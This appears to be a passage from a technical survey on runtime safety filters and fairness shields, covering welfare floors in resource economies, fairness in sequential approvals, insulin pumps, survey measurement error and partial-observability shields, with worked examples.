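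Minimising the time of crisis can be dangerous when the constraint protects people. Two years without any food count as a shorter crisis than three years slightly below the floor. An agency would need a second, lower floor that applies during the recovery, or a measure that also includes the depth of the shortfall.

### A sustainable region for food production

Capital can grow without limit in Solow's economy, but a food system may have to stay between a minimum and a maximum. Aschenbruck, Esterhuizen and colleagues (2020), in *Sustainability Analysis of Interconnected Food Production Systems via Theory of Barriers*, compute the kernel for a farm that feeds insect larvae to fish. They use the Lotka–Volterra equations, a standard model of predators and prey:

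ẋ₁ = αx₁ − βx₁x₂ + u₁x₁  and  ẋ₂ = δx₁x₂ − γx₂ + u₂x₂

Here x₁ is the amount of larvae and x₂ is the amount of fish. The Greek letters are new constants for growth, feeding and decline. The farmer adds larvae at a rate u₁ between 10 and 20 per hour and removes fish at a rate in the same range, so u₂ is negative. Both populations must stay between 0.5 and 10 units.

The theory of barriers finds the edge of the kernel by working backwards from points where the system can only just avoid a breach. For example, when larvae are at their minimum of 0.5, adding them at the maximum rate offsets what the fish eat only if there are at most 20/10.8 = 1.85 units of fish. From that point, the method runs the equations backwards in time, assuming the farmer always acts optimally. The resulting curve separates sustainable states from those where a breach is unavoidable. Three such curves, together with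 parts of the population limits, enclose the sustainable region. A farm with 0.6 units of larvae and 5 of fish satisfies every limit but lies outside this region, because even with maximum supply and harvest, the fish eat the larvae down below 0.5 before their own numbers fall far enough.

Aschenbruck and colleagues also prove that, as long as the farmer has any choice of rates, every state with both species present is unsafe under some permitted sequence of interventions. The farmer can therefore never switch the filter off, however healthy both populations look.

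The example demonstrates the method but is not a plan for a real farm. The feeding and growth figures come from published measurements, but the supply and harvest rates are at least 7,000 times the larvae's natural growth rate, and the calculation sets natural growth and decline to zero. The paper also lists δ as 5.94, which would put one of the curves' starting points at 1.68 units of larvae, but it gives that point as 1.54, which corresponds to a δ of about 6.5. A discrepancy of this size moves the edge of the region the farmer relies on.

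### Hospital beds and old figures

A health system's floor might be that everyone who needs intensive care gets a bed. Suppose a region has 400 such beds, and an epidemic doubles the number of patients in them every week. Restrictions can stop the growth, but only after two weeks, because people who are already infected continue to fall ill.

The region must then act by the time 100 beds are full, because the number of patients will reach 400 before it levels off. At 150, every patient still has a bed, but the region has left the kernel and will end up with 600 patients. If officials see week-old figures, they must act when the reported number reaches 50.

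An error in the growth rate does much more damage here than an error in a household's monthly costs, because it compounds. If the number of patients actually doubles every five days, it grows about eighteenfold in the three weeks between the day patients are counted and the day the restrictions take effect. Officials who follow the plan and act when the reported number reaches 50 end up with about 920 patients for 400 beds.

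### Total welfare, the worst off and a floor

Several allocations may keep everyone above the floor, and the agency still needs a way to choose among them. Hall and colleagues import the answer from social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. They start from three conditions on how an agency ranks outcomes:

- If everyone is better off in one outcome than in another, the agency prefers it.
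- The ranking of two outcomes depends only on how people fare in those two.
- Small errors in the welfare figures do not make the ranking jump.

Under these conditions, a single function of everyone's individual welfare determines the ranking. Its form depends on which comparisons between people the agency can justify. If the agency can compare gains and losses, the function is a weighted sum. If it can tell only who is worse off than whom, and also requires that helping the worse-off of two people never counts as a loss, the result is the maximin rule. If it can't compare people at all, it can use the Nash rule, which multiplies everyone's gains over a benchmark, such as receiving no service. The Nash rule relaxes the second condition and underlies "proportional fairness", which governs how internet connections share capacity.

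The table shows three possible plans for three people, with a floor of 40 and a benchmark of 0 for the Nash rule.

| Plan | A | B | C | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 90 | 30 | 215 | 256,500 |
| 2 | 85 | 70 | 42 | 197 | 249,900 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 48 | 148 | 120,000 |

Maximising the sum selects plan 1, and so does the Nash rule, despite its reputation for fairness. Maximin selects plan 3, which gives C 6 points more than plan 2 but gives the others 55 fewer. Maximising the sum subject to the floor selects plan 2.

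Reducing inequality is yet another aim. Durand and colleagues (2012) contrast guaranteeing minimum rights for all generations with minimising the inequality between them, within the limits of resources and production. Without such limits, minimising an inequality measure can make everyone worse off. Hall and colleagues show that, by the Gini index, a common measure of inequality, costs of 3 and 3 for two people are better than costs of 1 and 2.

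With a hard floor, a small change in estimated welfare can also force a large change of plan, a weakness that their third condition reveals. If C's estimated welfare under plan 2 falls from 42 to 39, the plan becomes unacceptable and the agency has to switch to plan 3, which lowers the total by 49 points. Noise in C's assessment could make the agency switch back and forth every month, with large changes for A and B each time. A penalty that increases gradually below the floor would avoid these jumps, but a large enough gain elsewhere could then outweigh a breach again.

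Social choice theory mostly concerns single decisions, whereas an agency decides every month about people whose situation depends on its earlier decisions. Hall and colleagues examine three ways to build social objectives into a controller and find gaps in each:

- **Feedback optimisation** adjusts decisions in response to measured outcomes. Its guarantees cover only the state in which the system eventually settles, so an allocator could pass the test by bringing everyone to 60 after two years, even if C spends the first winter at 20.
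- **Stochastic optimal control** plans for random events. The designer has to choose how to add up welfare over time and whether to judge people's prospects or their actual outcomes. A monthly lottery for one home-care place gives two people equal prospects but may leave one of them without care all year.
- **Model predictive control** repeatedly plans several steps ahead. How to certify its social objective in the presence of constraints, or along the whole path, remains unclear.

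The last gap matters most for a welfare floor, which must hold along the whole path. If its model is correct, a predictive safety filter can guarantee that the floor holds, but not that the resulting path is the best by the chosen measure of welfare.

### Models that people dispute and respond to

All these guarantees depend on a model of how people or economies behave, and such models often disagree. *Advocating Feedback Control for Human-Earth System Applications* (Cavraro, 2024) compares three models that researchers use to plan climate policy. If social and economic trends continue much as before, the models project similar total energy use, between 1,146 and 1,278 exajoules, but their projections for coal range from 235 to 510 exajoules.

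Small differences in a model can also greatly change the floor that can be guaranteed forever. If α in the resource economy is 0.4 instead of 0.5, output from the original 8 units of capital and 4 of extraction is 19% lower, but the highest sustainable floor drops by 36%, from 3 to 1.9. With α = 0.3 it is only 1. A society that can't settle which of these values is right could promise only a floor that all three allow, which means cutting it by two thirds, from 3 to 1.

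Cavraro's proposed remedy is feedback, which means measuring the actual state after each step and planning again from there. The paper sets out a framework and names a minimum level of global welfare as one possible target, but does not test whether the framework could protect that minimum. Martinet suggests estimating the probability that a set of floors will hold across many uncertain scenarios. This makes the risk explicit but requires someone to assign probabilities to the scenarios.

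Feedback works well for errors that show up in time to correct them, but some show up too late. The formula for c⁺ assumes that the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital can replace the resource, is 1. If it is below 1, Martinet notes, total future output is limited and no floor can last forever. If it is above 1, the economy can manage without the resource. Economies with elasticities of 0.9 and 1.1 can have the same output today and respond almost identically to small changes in extraction. The difference becomes clear only when the resource is scarce, and by then the society may have used up what it needed to sustain even a lower floor.

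Unlike brakes and motors, people also respond to the policies based on a model. Hall and colleagues point out that people may misreport their preferences when the allocation depends on what they report. People who report honestly may also change their behaviour. If an agency protects every household with less than 800 euros in savings, some households have a reason to stay below 800. If the public hears that hospitals have beds to spare, people may meet more often and speed up the epidemic.

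Prices can respond too. Keeping Ana and Ben at their floors takes 3 units a month, and an agency with 4 units can do this indefinitely. If landlords learn about the grants and raise rents by half of every payment, the same protection takes 6 units. An agency relying on records from before the scheme would still conclude that it can sustain both floors, although the true kernel is now empty.

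## Guaranteeing minimum outcomes for groups in a stream of decisions

The filters described so far all depend on predictions of how people's welfare will change. A filter can avoid relying on these predictions if it protects something it can count. Many public decisions involve approving or rejecting applicants one at a time, and a program can easily record how many people in each group were approved. Researchers have built shields that enforce rules about these counts, including a minimum approval rate for each group.

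### Fairness that depends on the past

Suppose countries A and B will share 80,000 vaccine doses over four months. In one plan, each gets 10,000 doses a month. In another, A gets 20,000 in each of the first two months, and B gets the same in the last two. Both countries end up with 40,000 doses, but under the second plan B waits two months for its first delivery, so the plan passes a fairness check at the end of the four months but fails a monthly one. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen et al., 2023) uses this example to argue that fairness often depends on the whole history of decisions.

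To check such a rule, a program has to add a memory of past decisions to the state. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a finite memory is enough exactly when the measure of how people have fared takes finitely many values and a finite automaton can compute it. A finite memory is therefore not enough for a running total that can grow forever, although a real programme may end before its memory runs out. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) keeps the memory bounded by giving older events less weight. If an agency reduced the weight of each past shortfall by 10% a month, a shortfall would keep only 28% of its weight after a year, even if nobody had made up for it.

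Alamdari and colleagues train policies to score well for fairness, averaged over all possible runs. A policy with a good average can still treat people unfairly in a particular run. Fairness shields aim to rule this out.

### How a fairness shield decides

In *Fairness Shields*, Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024) consider applicants who arrive one at a time and belong to one of two groups. The shield receives each applicant's group, a classifier's recommended decision and the penalty for overriding it, then makes the final decision. The penalty can be the same for everyone, or it can be lower when the classifier is less confident.

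A common fairness rule, demographic parity, limits the gap between the two groups' approval rates:

|approvals in A / applicants in A − approvals in B / applicants in B| ≤ κ

The shield must meet this limit after T decisions in every possible run. Among all the ways to do so, it uses the one with the lowest expected cost. To find it, a program works backwards from the horizon. A complete history has a value of 0 if it meets the limit and ∞ if it doesn't. For an earlier history h, the value is the expected future cost:

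v(h) = Σ P(next applicant) × min(v(h after following), v(h after overriding) + c)

Suppose an agency will decide 20 applications for emergency grants from two districts, North and South, and the limit is 0.15. Each new applicant is equally likely to come from either district, the classifier is equally likely to recommend approval or rejection, and each override costs 1. After 19 decisions, the agency has approved 6 of 10 applicants from North and 4 of 9 from South.

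| Last applicant | Gap after approval | Gap after rejection |
|---|---|---|
| From North | 7/11 − 4/9 = 0.19 | 6/11 − 4/9 = 0.10 |
| From South | 6/10 − 5/10 = 0.10 | 6/10 − 4/10 = 0.20 |

The shield must reject the last applicant if they come from North and approve them if they come from South, however strong their case is. This overrides the classifier half the time, so the expected cost is 0.5.

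One step earlier, the agency had approved 4 of 8 applicants from South, and the classifier recommended rejecting the ninth. Rejecting the applicant led to the situation in the table, where the expected cost was 0.5. Approving the applicant would have cost 1 but avoided any later override, because either decision about the last applicant would then have met the limit. The shield followed the recommendation because 0.5 is less than 1. If the case had been borderline, with an override cost of 0.3, the shield would have approved the applicant.

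With 100 applicants, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible histories, far too many to examine one by one. But the rule depends on only four counters, the numbers of applicants and approvals in each group. Histories with the same counts have the same value, so the program calculates one value for each combination of counts, or about 4.6 million values. For a rule with p counters, |X| possible inputs and T applicants, the computing time grows as Tᵖ × |X|, which is polynomial in T. The shields for demographic parity took about a second to compute.

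The program needs an estimate of how often each kind of applicant will appear. A poor estimate makes its interventions less efficient, but the limit on the gap still holds. This is an advantage over filters whose guarantees depend on predicting welfare.

Cano and colleagues also enforce equal opportunity, which compares approval rates only among people who should have been approved. For this, the shield needs data after each decision on whether the person should have been approved. A lender can learn whether a borrower repays, but it never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

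### Equality without a floor

A shield can always meet a limit on the gap by approving everyone or rejecting everyone. Cano and colleagues use this fact to show that a suitable shield exists. For an agency with little money, rejecting everyone is the easier of the two. A limit on the gap and a minimum approval rate therefore protect people in different ways:

| Approval rates in North and South | Is the gap at most 10 points? | Are both rates at least 40%? |
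|---|---|---|
| 0% and 0% | Yes | No |
| 90% and 45% | No | Yes |
| 50% and 45% | Yes | Yes |

The definition also treats the gap as zero when one group has no applicants, so an agency could satisfy it by discouraging everyone in South from applying. Alamdari and colleagues' definition of unfairness to an individual is relative too. Under it, a history is unfair to anyone who has less than the average, so a history that leaves everyone with nothing does not count as unfair.

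*Fairness Shields* includes a condition that does set a minimum. It calls a group's approval rate its "welfare", although this number doesn't show how much successful applicants receive or how well they live. A sequence of decisions has bounded welfare if the rate for each group lies between two limits:

l ≤ approvals in the group / applicants in the group ≤ u

The lower limit, l, is a floor for each group's rate. Adding the upper limit, u, restricts the gap between the groups, since two rates that both lie between l and u can't differ by more than u − l. An agency that wanted only the floor could set u to 1.

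### From one period to the next

An agency might use the same shield every quarter and want its protection to hold for the whole year. Bounded welfare has this property, and the proof is short. Suppose a group has nᵢ applicants and aᵢ approvals in period i, and the bounds hold in every period:

l × nᵢ ≤ aᵢ ≤ u × nᵢ

Adding these inequalities over all periods gives:

l × Σnᵢ ≤ Σaᵢ ≤ u × Σnᵢ

Dividing by Σnᵢ shows that the approval rate for the whole year also lies between l and u.

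A limit on the gap can hold in every period and fail for the year. Cano and colleagues give a counterexample, shown here for periods of 100 decisions. (The paper misprints the counts for the second period. The counts below produce the gap it states.)

| Period | Approvals in A | Approvals in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 of 1 | 0 of 99 | 0 |
| Second | 99 of 99 | 1 of 1 | 0 |
| Both | 99 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 98 points |

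In a less extreme case, the agency approves 1 of 20 applicants from A and 1 of 180 from B in one period, then 179 of 180 from A and 19 of 20 from B in the next. The gap is about 4 percentage points in each period but 80 points overall. In both examples, the agency was strict when most applicants came from B and generous when most came from A. Bounded welfare prevents this by keeping the approval rate in the same range every period. A limit on the gap in each period also holds overall if the two groups have equal numbers of applicants in each period.

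Bounds on the approval rate are harder to meet when a group is small. With only two applicants, the rate must be 0%, 50% or 100%, so it can't lie between 20% and 40%. Cano and colleagues prove that a shield can guarantee a lower bound l and an upper bound u if each group has at least 1/(u − l) applicants in the period. For bounds of 30% and 50%, that means five. One way to meet these bounds is to keep the number of approvals at 30% of applicants so far, rounded up, which gives 2 of 5, 2 of 6, 3 of 7 and so on.

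If either group has fewer than five applicants in a period, the shield has nothing to enforce for either group. A floor with no upper limit avoids this problem, because the agency can meet it by approving everyone, as long as it has the money.

### The experiments

Cano and colleagues tested their shields on four standard datasets: Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and Bank Marketing. The classifiers predicted outcomes such as income, reoffending and creditworthiness, and the groups differed by race, gender or age. Four of the five training methods were designed to reduce bias. The researchers simulated 30 runs, with 100 decisions for demographic parity and 75 for equal opportunity, and set limits of 5 to 20 points on the gap between groups.

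Without a shield, the classifiers broke the limit in 44% of cases for demographic parity and 65% for equal opportunity. With a shield, they never broke it at the horizon, as the method guarantees. With a limit of 10 points, enforcing demographic parity usually reduced accuracy by less than 2 percentage points and always by less than 9. Enforcing equal opportunity on German Credit reduced accuracy by more than 50 points from about 75%, making the shielded decisions less accurate than random guessing.

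A second set of experiments used ten consecutive periods of 50 decisions each, with 20 runs and classifiers trained without any bias reduction. It compared three designs: a gap shield that restarts each period without considering earlier ones, a bounded-welfare shield, and a gap shield recomputed each period to account for past decisions. Each design's guarantee depends on an assumption about how many people from each group apply. Each cell in the table gives the figure for demographic parity first, then the one for equal opportunity.

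| Shield | Assumption held | Gap stayed within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Gap shield that restarts | 0% / 0% | 95.7% / 100% |
| Bounded welfare | 43.8% / 4.1% | 83.1% / 56.4% |
| Recomputed gap shield | 100% / 49.8% | 100% / 100% |

The bounded-welfare shield did worst because it often stopped intervening. With a limit of 10 points, it needs at least ten applicants from each group in every period. In the bank data, the smaller age group makes up only 2.6% of records, so a period of 50 decisions would include only one or two of its members on average. This requirement is missed even more often for equal opportunity, which counts only people who should have been approved. Such a group floor therefore tends to go unenforced where a minority is small. The last column measures the gap between groups, so it doesn't show how often a group fell below its floor.

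With a 10-point limit on demographic parity, bounded welfare also reduced accuracy by 6 to 12 points, compared with at most about 2 points for the recomputed shield.

No shield can always control the gap between two groups' approval rates when one group is very small. If a group has had only two applicants and one was approved, the next decision moves its approval rate from 1/2 to either 1/3 or 2/3. No rate for the other group is within 10 percentage points of both, so the shield can't prepare for that applicant.

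### Random overrides

A simple fairness shield does nothing until the limit is close, then takes over completely. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) proposes a more gradual method, in which the shield overrides decisions at random, with a probability that rises as the approval rate moves away from a chosen pivot.

The basic version protects a single approval rate. Let μ be the share of applicants approved so far, and let ζ(μ) be an "energy function" that is zero at the pivot and rises on either side. While μ is below the pivot, the shield keeps every approval and turns each rejection into an approval with probability ζ(μ). Above the pivot, it turns approvals into rejections in the same way. With a pivot of 0.5 and ζ(μ) = 4(μ − 0.5)², the shield overrides a rejection with probability 4% when μ is 0.4, 16% when it is 0.3 and 36% when it is 0.2.

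If the classifier approves a constant share p of applicants, the overall rate settles at a point μ* between p and the pivot. For p below the pivot, this point satisfies:

μ* = p + (1 − p) × ζ(μ*)

If the classifier approves 30% and the agency wants 50%, the energy function must equal 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, at μ = 0.5, which requires a pivot above 0.5. In the long run, the shield overrides 20% of all decisions, the difference between the two rates.

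The short-run guarantee is less certain. After an initial period, the probability that the rate is outside a range from L to U at decision t is at most:

e^(−t(μ* − L)²/32) + e^(−t(U − μ*)²/32)

For a target of 50% and a range from 40% to 60%, this bound is above 100% for the first 2,200 decisions and falls to 5% only after about 11,800. Because it greatly overstates the risk for early decisions, the design procedure calculates their probability of a breach directly and uses the bound only for later ones.

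Another result comes closer to guaranteeing a minimum for a group. If the classifier's behaviour changes unpredictably, the approval rate may never settle, but in the long run it can't stay below the point L at which ζ(L) = L. For the energy function above, L is 0.25. If an agency used a separate energy shield for South, a quarter of South's applicants would eventually be approved even if the allocator rejected them all. The shield would choose those people at random, and the guarantee sets no limit on how many decisions it takes to reach that rate.

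A two-group version controls the gap between the groups' approval rates. Cano and colleagues compared it with the earlier shields on COMPAS, Adult and German Credit, using runs of 500 decisions. All the shields had a limit of 15 percentage points on this gap, and the energy shield also had a long-run target of 7.5.

| Shield | Average final gap | Average number of overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Energy shield | 2.6 points | 24.7 |
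| Gap shield that restarts | 3.6 points | 23.5 |
| Recomputed gap shield | 7.2 points | 5.9 |

The energy shield produced the smallest gap but needed about four times as many overrides as the recomputed shield. Which shield is better depends on how much an override matters to the person affected.

### Accepting an override

Suppose the last applicant from North has a strong case and the classifier recommends a grant, but the shield rejects her because the agency has already approved too many applicants from her district. She would have got the grant if she had applied a week earlier. The shield protects equality between the districts, but in doing so it breaks the equal-treatment rule described earlier, under which people with the same relevant facts get the same decision.

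Some applicants from North may have owed their approval to the classifier's bias towards North, as a defender of the shield could argue, but the shield cannot determine whether she was one of them. She may also struggle to appeal. The Medicaid rules require a notice to give specific reasons for a cut, but a similar letter to her could only explain how the agency had treated other people.

A random override may be easier to accept, since everyone in the same position has the same chance. People often accept a lottery when their claims are equally strong and there isn't enough for all of them. But an energy shield's probabilities depend on past decisions and ignore the strength of the current case, so a destitute applicant is as likely to lose an approval as someone who barely qualifies. A fairness shield can do better if the cost of an override reflects the strength of the case, although the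 experiments with fairness shields used the same cost for everyone.

Whether the shield overrides rejections or approvals matters even more. To enforce only a minimum approval rate, a shield just needs to turn some rejections into approvals, so nobody loses a grant through an override unless the extra approvals use up the budget. If the shield must also limit the gap between groups or keep the approval rate below a maximum, it may have to take grants away.

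Cano and colleagues suggest that where human experts make the final decision, a shield could correct the classifier's recommendations before the experts see them. A caseworker could then approve the applicant from North after all. But if caseworkers can reverse the shield's corrections, the shield no longer guarantees the limit on the gap.

### Why a group floor guarantees nothing to an individual

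Suppose the same 100 people from South apply for help every month, and the floor requires the agency to approve at least 40% of them. The agency can meet the floor every month, and over the whole year, by approving the same 40 people each time and never helping the other 60. An allocator trying to save money would have a reason to do this, because it could approve the 40 smallest claims and reject the people who need the most.

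Minimum rates for separate groups can also fail to protect people who belong to more than one. Suppose an agency guarantees approval rates of at least 40% for women and for disabled people. It approves 45 of 90 non-disabled women, 20 of 40 disabled men and none of 10 disabled women. The rate is 45% for women and 40% for disabled people, so the agency meets both guarantees while rejecting every disabled woman.

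Adding a floor for disabled women would fix this case, but smaller groups make approval rates harder to control, and there will always be other combinations without a floor. If the agency divides people until each group contains one person who applies once, any floor above zero requires it to approve everybody. If each person applies every month, a 40% floor still allows seven rejections a year, which could come in a row. To protect individuals, the agency needs a rule about each person's welfare, since even an approved applicant may receive too little to live on.

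## Filtering when wellbeing cannot be observed directly

A rule about each person's welfare requires measuring that welfare. The examples so far have mostly assumed that the filter can read a welfare score directly, although a real agency has only proxies such as survey answers and income records. But in medicine, one kind of runtime filter already protects people, using a measurement taken from inside the body.

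### Insulin pumps

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to lower their blood glucose. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, in which glucose falls so low that a person can become confused, have a seizure or lose consciousness. An insulin pump delivers a small basal dose around the clock, while a sensor under the skin reports the glucose level every five minutes. A program connecting the two can block the dose when glucose is low. The programmed dose is the proposed action, the minimum glucose level is the floor, and the fallback action is to deliver nothing.

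The first systems suspended insulin when glucose fell to a set limit. *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy* points out that this is too slow to treat an episode of low glucose that has already begun, because insulin already in the body keeps working. Newer systems act on a forecast. Basal-IQ, for example, suspends insulin if it predicts that glucose will fall to 80 mg/dL or lower within 30 minutes, or if glucose is already at 70 or below.

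Bergenstal and colleagues (2013) tested suspension at the limit in the ASPIRE In-Home trial. They randomly assigned 247 people with night-time hypoglycaemia to three months with or without the feature. Those with it had 1.5 night-time episodes a week, compared with 2.2 for those without it. Four people had a severe episode, all in the group without suspension. In the PROLOG trial, Forlenza and colleagues (2018) gave 103 people three weeks with Basal-IQ and three weeks with an ordinary pump and sensor, in random order. The median share of time below 70 mg/dL was 2.6% with Basal-IQ and 3.2% without it, or about 37 and 46 minutes a day. Average glucose was the same in both periods.

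*Utility and precision evidence of technology*, a systematic review, found 11 studies of these two designs, with 1,130 participants. Ten were randomised, but device manufacturers funded five and three more received support in kind. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pools trials of a later automated system. The system reduced time with glucose below 70 mg/dL by 0.42 percentage points overall and 0.57 points at night, but did not change it significantly during the day.

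These filters work because they have a frequent measurement, a well-understood effect and a safe fallback. Glucose tends to rise when insulin stops, and most people can go without basal insulin for a short time. According to *Severe Hypoglycemia*, a pump that suspends at the limit resumes the programmed dose within two hours, and ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin, is rare. *Combining continuous glucose monitoring and insulin pumps* reports a slight increase in high glucose as a side effect. The filter reduces time below the floor but doesn't eliminate it, because it can only withhold insulin, not add sugar.

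### What a survey answer measures

A benefits agency cannot observe wellbeing directly. The usual substitute is to ask people how satisfied they are with their lives. Krueger and Schkade (2008), in *The Reliability of Subjective Well-Being Measures*, interviewed 229 women twice, two weeks apart. The correlation between their two answers about life satisfaction was 0.59. Lucas and Donnellan (2012) used four national panel studies with more than 68,000 participants and estimated the reliability of a single life-satisfaction question at around 0.7.

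Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that comes from real differences between people rather than random error. The correlation between answers given two weeks apart is only a rough estimate of it. The correlation falls if someone's life changes between the two answers, even though both were accurate, and rises if someone says 8 out of politeness both times, because the same error is repeated.

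Surveys are also infrequent. A glucose sensor takes 288 readings a day, whereas a typical national panel interviews people once a year. Some people never respond, and people who are ill, frightened or about to lose their homes may be the least likely to respond. A filter that treats a missing response as a passing score leaves them unprotected, but one that treats it as a breach requires the agency to visit everyone who ignores a questionnaire.

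Infants and people with advanced dementia can't answer questions about their wellbeing. A relative or carer can answer for them, but may misjudge how they feel or have a reason to say that all is well. A care home that loses funding when its residents' wellbeing scores are low shouldn't be the only source of those scores.

### The margin an uncertain answer requires

Suppose an agency asks about life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10 and sets the floor at 4. Answers have a standard deviation of 2 and a reliability of 0.59, and errors follow a normal distribution. The random error in one answer then has a standard deviation of:

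2 × √(1 − 0.59) = 1.28

To be 95% confident from the answer alone that someone is above the floor, the agency needs an answer of at least 4 + 1.645 × 1.28 = 6.11.

The agency can also use what it knows about the population. If the mean is m and a person answers y, the best estimate of the person's true score is:

m + 0.59 × (y − m)

This pulls the answer towards the mean, since an unusually low or high answer is partly due to error. The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of 2 × √(0.59 × 0.41) = 0.98, so the estimate must be at least 4 + 1.645 × 0.98 = 5.62. The table shows the lowest answer that meets this requirement for a population with a mean of 7 and for a worse-off group with a mean of 5 and the same spread.

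| Information used | Answer needed | People who answer below this | People truly below 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone, in a population with a mean of 7 | 6.11 | 33% | 2.5% |
| Answer and the population mean of 7 | 4.66 | 12% | 2.5% |
| Answer and the group mean of 5 | 6.05 | 70% | 26% |

A filter that uses the answer alone treats a third of the population as possibly below the floor, although only one person in forty is below it. Most of the extra protection goes to people who don't need it, which may leave too little money for those who do.

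Using the population mean saves money but protects unusual people less well. Someone whose true score is 3 has a 10% chance of giving an answer that passes, compared with less than 1% under the stricter threshold. The 95% confidence holds only on average among people who give the same answer, and most of the errors affect people far below the mean.

The estimated risk also depends on which mean the agency uses. If it applies the population mean to a member of the worse-off group who answers 5, it calculates a 3% risk that this person is below the floor. With the group's own mean, the risk is 15%. Using group means fixes this error, but two people who give the same answer may then get different help. A struggling person in a prosperous area would have to report a lower score than a neighbour across the boundary to get the same protection.

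All three thresholds apply only on the day of the answer. If a person's true score can fall by half a point a month, the answer alone must be at least 7.6 to cover the three months until the next survey. For an annual survey it would have to be 12.1, which is above the top of the scale. Asking more often shortens the period each answer must cover, and four answers with independent errors would also lower the basic threshold from 6.11 to 5.05, but neither effect would help with the person who says 8 every time.

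### Filtering on everything that might be true

A filter can account for uncertainty by tracking all the states the system might be in. Researchers call a probability distribution over these states a belief. After each action and observation, the filter updates the belief, giving more weight to states that make the observation likely. It then checks what a proposed action would do across the whole belief.

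Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, compute shields that need only the set of possible states, not their probabilities. The method resembles ordinary shield synthesis, except that each position in the game is a set of states. The shield permits an action only if the agent can still follow the rule from every state that remains possible, whatever it observes next.

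The earlier household needs 1 or 2 units a month, and the agency must grant at least 4 units minus the total of the household's reserve and any grant on its way. If the agency knows only that this total is 2, 3 or 4, the shield requires the maximum grant of 2 units every month, even though the household may need no grant, until a bank statement or a visit rules out the lowest total.

Carr and colleagues tested their shields in six grid-based tasks, with learning agents that saw only part of their surroundings. In 5,000 training episodes, agents without a shield broke the rule 3,153 times on average, while shielded agents never did. Agents given the set of possible states but no shield were still unsafe. When the researchers removed the shield suddenly during training, violations rose to 1,867, but removing it gradually kept them to 27.

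The guarantee requires a model that contains every transition that can happen. If the rule also requires the agent to eventually reach a goal, the model must contain no impossible transitions either. These conditions are easy to meet in a grid world, but not with survey answers. If errors follow a normal distribution, an answer of 9 makes a true score of 3 extremely unlikely but doesn't rule it out. No answer shrinks the set of possible states, so the agency would need to use probabilities and set an acceptable level of risk.

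Barrier functions can include a similar allowance for error. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, add a safety margin to the barrier condition. In simplified notation, their condition is:

estimated rate of change of h − ε × (A + B‖u‖) ≥ −α(ĥ)

Here ĥ is the estimated margin above the floor, ε is the largest possible error in the estimated state, and ‖u‖ is the size of the action. A and B measure how sensitive the condition is to this error. The term with B matters when the effect of an action depends on the state. A large intervention is then riskier because its effect is less certain.

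In the earlier example, Ben's estimated margin was 1, he lost 2 units a month without help, and α was 0.5. If the estimate can be wrong by up to 0.5, A is 0.5. B is 0 because a unit of grant always has the same effect. The filter must raise his minimum grant by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 units, from 1.5 to 1.75. This is what he would need if his true margin were 0.5.

Dean and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simulated Segway. The method's guarantee allows for imperfect readings of a measurement, provided the error has a known limit and each measurement corresponds to only one state. A clear camera image may contain enough information to work out a vehicle's position, but people in very different situations can give the same life-satisfaction score of 5, and reading the score perfectly would not distinguish them.

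### When the same record needs opposite actions

Suppose two tenants with dementia each have their benefits paid to a nephew, who also answers the agency's questionnaire. The first tenant's nephew buys her food, while the second tenant's nephew keeps the money and leaves her hungry. The agency has the same information about both tenants, so any rule that suspends the second tenant's payments also suspends the first's, which would leave her hungry too.

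No filter that uses only these records can protect both women. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) gives a short proof. A filter that receives the same information in two states makes the same decision in both, so if an action is safe in one state and unsafe in the other, the filter is wrong about one of them. A shield that tracks both possibilities finds no permitted action. Choosing at random only changes which woman goes hungry, and a larger safety margin cannot help either.

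The agency needs another action that keeps both women fed until it learns more, such as delivering food while a social worker visits. In one of Carr and colleagues' tasks, an agent similarly scanned the grid to locate a pursuing robot after its shield had blocked two directions of movement. Looking for information works only if some action keeps everyone safe in the meantime, so if the social worker has a six-week waiting list, the food deliveries must last six weeks.

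Waiting for the records to reveal the difference may not work. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, construct a system with a visible part x₁ and a hidden part x₂. In the case that matters here, x₁ stays at zero and the rest reduces to:

ẋ₂ = g·x₂  and  h = 1 − ℓ·x₂

The growth rate g and the weight ℓ are positive, and h is the true safety margin. If x₂ starts at zero, it stays there and the system is always safe. If it starts even slightly above zero, it grows without limit and the system eventually becomes unsafe. The visible part is identical in both cases, so a monitor that observes only that part can never detect the failure.

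A household could be in a similar position if it secretly owes 100 euros to a lender who charges 10% a month. After three years without payments it owes about 3,100 euros, while its reported income and rent look the same as a neighbour's. The debt would probably show up eventually as missed rent, and the filter could then respond if that warning came early enough.

Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian prove that a finite extra margin can be enough if the hidden problem shrinks by itself, as grief often does. The margin must cover the model's errors and the largest difference in safety between states that look the same. For a household, the agency would need to know how much worse off any household with the same records could be. It could learn this only by collecting better information about some of those households.

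### Filters that learn what danger looks like

Instead of defining the state by hand, a designer can train a world model, a program that learns to predict the consequences of actions. The model compresses each observation into a list of numbers, its latent state. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a filter that works entirely with latent states:

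1. They trained a world model on recordings of a robot's camera images and actions.
2. They labelled images that showed a failure and trained a classifier to recognise the corresponding latent states.
3. They used the model's predictions to learn which latent states lead to failure whatever the robot does, and which actions best avoid it.
4. At runtime, the filter predicts the result of each proposed action and switches to the safest known action if the result is too close to failure.

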